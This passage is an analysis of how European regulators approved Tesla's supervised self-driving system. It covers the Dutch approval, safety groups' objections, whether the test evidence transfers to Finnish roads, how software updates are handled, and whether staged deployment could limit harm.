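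Other emails show Tesla trying to scale back the review and, with some success, to influence the test methods. RDW says that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence. This is true of type approval in general, but Article 39 requires proof of equivalent safety, and RDW could publish the number of test miles, the kinds of road and the failures it found without revealing how Tesla's network works.

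The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, asked RDW nine questions a few days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC wanted evidence that the system is safer than the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how RDW had assessed drivers' overreliance after weeks or months of use. The last question matters because studies have found that drivers' habits change over that time.

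RDW's published explanation partly addresses supervision. The car checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel, and it locks out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. RDW concludes that this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. This is plausible, but the explanation includes no reaction times or crash rates to support it.

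The sharpest dispute has been about speed. ETSC (2026) argued in September that the function for exceeding the limit breached UN and EU rules. According to InsideEVs, Tesla says the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Claims Journal (2026) reported in June that an Estonian official gave a similar reason for accepting the system. Legal responsibility may determine who pays a speeding fine, but a faster car still needs more distance to stop. The reduction to 10% addresses much of the practical objection, but not the legal one.

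ETSC also objects that the vote will affect more than one company. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the Commission authorises an exemption, it must propose changes to the underlying UN regulation. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the new rules. Evidence about one company's policy and driver monitoring would then have helped open the market to policies that nobody has tested in this process.

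### Does Dutch evidence hold in Finland?

RDW warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable. This weakens both the argument that American crash investigations should block the European system and the use of North American collision rates to support it.

The software varies less within Europe, but the roads still differ. Traficom made its own assessment rather than simply accepting the Dutch approval. It examined sudden mistakes on slippery roads and overtaking where bends and hills block the view. It was also concerned about how drivers take back control, since a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grip it while the system may still be turning it. Its overall view of the system was positive, but it noted that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it has not been trained for.

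Some Dutch evidence should carry over to Finland better than the rest.

| Evidence from the Netherlands | Would it hold in Finland? |
|---|---|
| Delay between a command and braking or steering | Yes, with the same hardware |
| Whether the cabin camera notices a driver looking away | Mostly |
| Obeying signs and priority rules | Only where the two countries share them |
| Overtaking on hilly, winding roads | Not much |
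| Drivers regaining control on ice | Hardly at all |

Driving 3.9 million miles in each of the 27 member states would add up to 105 million miles, so a local test should concentrate on what is different there. If the system met slow traffic at 150 separate bends and hills and never began to overtake dangerously, the upper limit on its rate of that error at similar places would be 2%. For ice, a better test would put ordinary owners on a track and make the car steer wrongly without warning. Tesla's engineers have driven in Finland under test permits for several years, but they know the system too well to show how an owner would respond.

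Local tests can also reveal perception errors. A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's system often misreads speed limits, according to a September headline in Claims Journal. Wayve's adaptation results suggest that collecting more local recordings might fix such errors.

Most national authorities do not seem to have repeated the Dutch work, so twelve recognitions based on the same tests do not amount to twelve independent findings of safety. Claims Journal reports that other countries' regulators rely heavily on the Dutch work. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports that Tesla asked Sweden to approve the system four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators had reviewed any documentation.

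### When the software changes

An approval covers a particular version of a system, but makers can update a car's software overnight. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires the maker to have an audited process for updates. Before each release, the maker must determine whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must assess the change and, where necessary, extend the approval. Under EU rules for driverless vehicles, the software relevant to the approval also carries an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car is running.

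These rules suit a conventional program, where engineers can often show that a change to the parking software does not affect the motorway software. Engineers cannot show this when a single retrained network does both jobs. An identification number would indicate that the software had changed, but engineers would need to run new tests to find out how.

A sensible rule would treat every retrained policy as a relevant change and require a fixed set of closed-loop tests, with some scenarios hidden from the maker. This would delay small updates, including those that fix dangerous faults, so the authority would also need a fast procedure for urgent repairs.

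The same rules apply when an owner adds the system to an existing car. Traficom decided that about 6,500 suitable Teslas in Finland would generally not need a new inspection, because the Dutch authority had already assessed cars with the system installed. One update could therefore bring the policy to thousands of Finnish drivers almost at once, unless a regulator or Tesla staged the rollout.

American carmakers certify updates themselves, as they do new cars. Britain's Act lets the government change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer meets the standard, which could happen if an update makes it worse.

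### Is the public part of the experiment?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026) argues that Europe's rules for driverless vehicles never resolve the main uncertainties before approval. Regulators cannot fully inspect a driving system or verify in a laboratory how it will behave on real roads. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore limits the operating domain, focuses testing on the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and relies more on road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an experiment that never ends.

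The description is largely right, since nobody can drive 30 million hours before approval. But the alternative to learning in public would be to ban driverless vehicles indefinitely, which would also do harm if they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury record, the strongest evidence so far that a driverless system can be safer, exists only because the company was allowed to drive on public roads.

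Staged deployment can limit the harm done before regulators learn how safe a system is. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would reach 3.9 million miles in 19 days. At the American rate for human drivers, there would be about three injuries over that distance, and a system twice as dangerous would cause about six. A regulator could halt the deployment at that point, before ten times as many vehicles caused ten times as much harm. Deaths are harder to assess this way because the same fleet would take more than three and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

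This defence works only if each stage has a limit and a rule for stopping, and if somebody other than the maker checks the results. The 1,500-vehicle cap is one such limit, and the maker must report on safety in service. But the reports go to the authorities, so the people sharing the road may never see them. Consent is also a problem, because a cyclist cannot opt out of encountering a robotaxi the way a patient can refuse to join a surgical trial.

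Eriksson's criticism concerns driverless vehicles, but it fits Tesla's supervised system even better. The Netherlands could have been the first stage, and ETSC asked other countries to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads, as Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reported in June. Instead, twelve states recognised the Dutch approval within eight months. Article 39 allows the Commission to cap the number of vehicles, and France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on its roads. ETSC wants a European agency to collect data, investigate serious crashes and publish its findings (ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*). EU-wide approval could still be staged with a cap and such an agency. Otherwise, the system could spread across the EU before independent researchers have enough data to tell whether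 it is causing more crashes.
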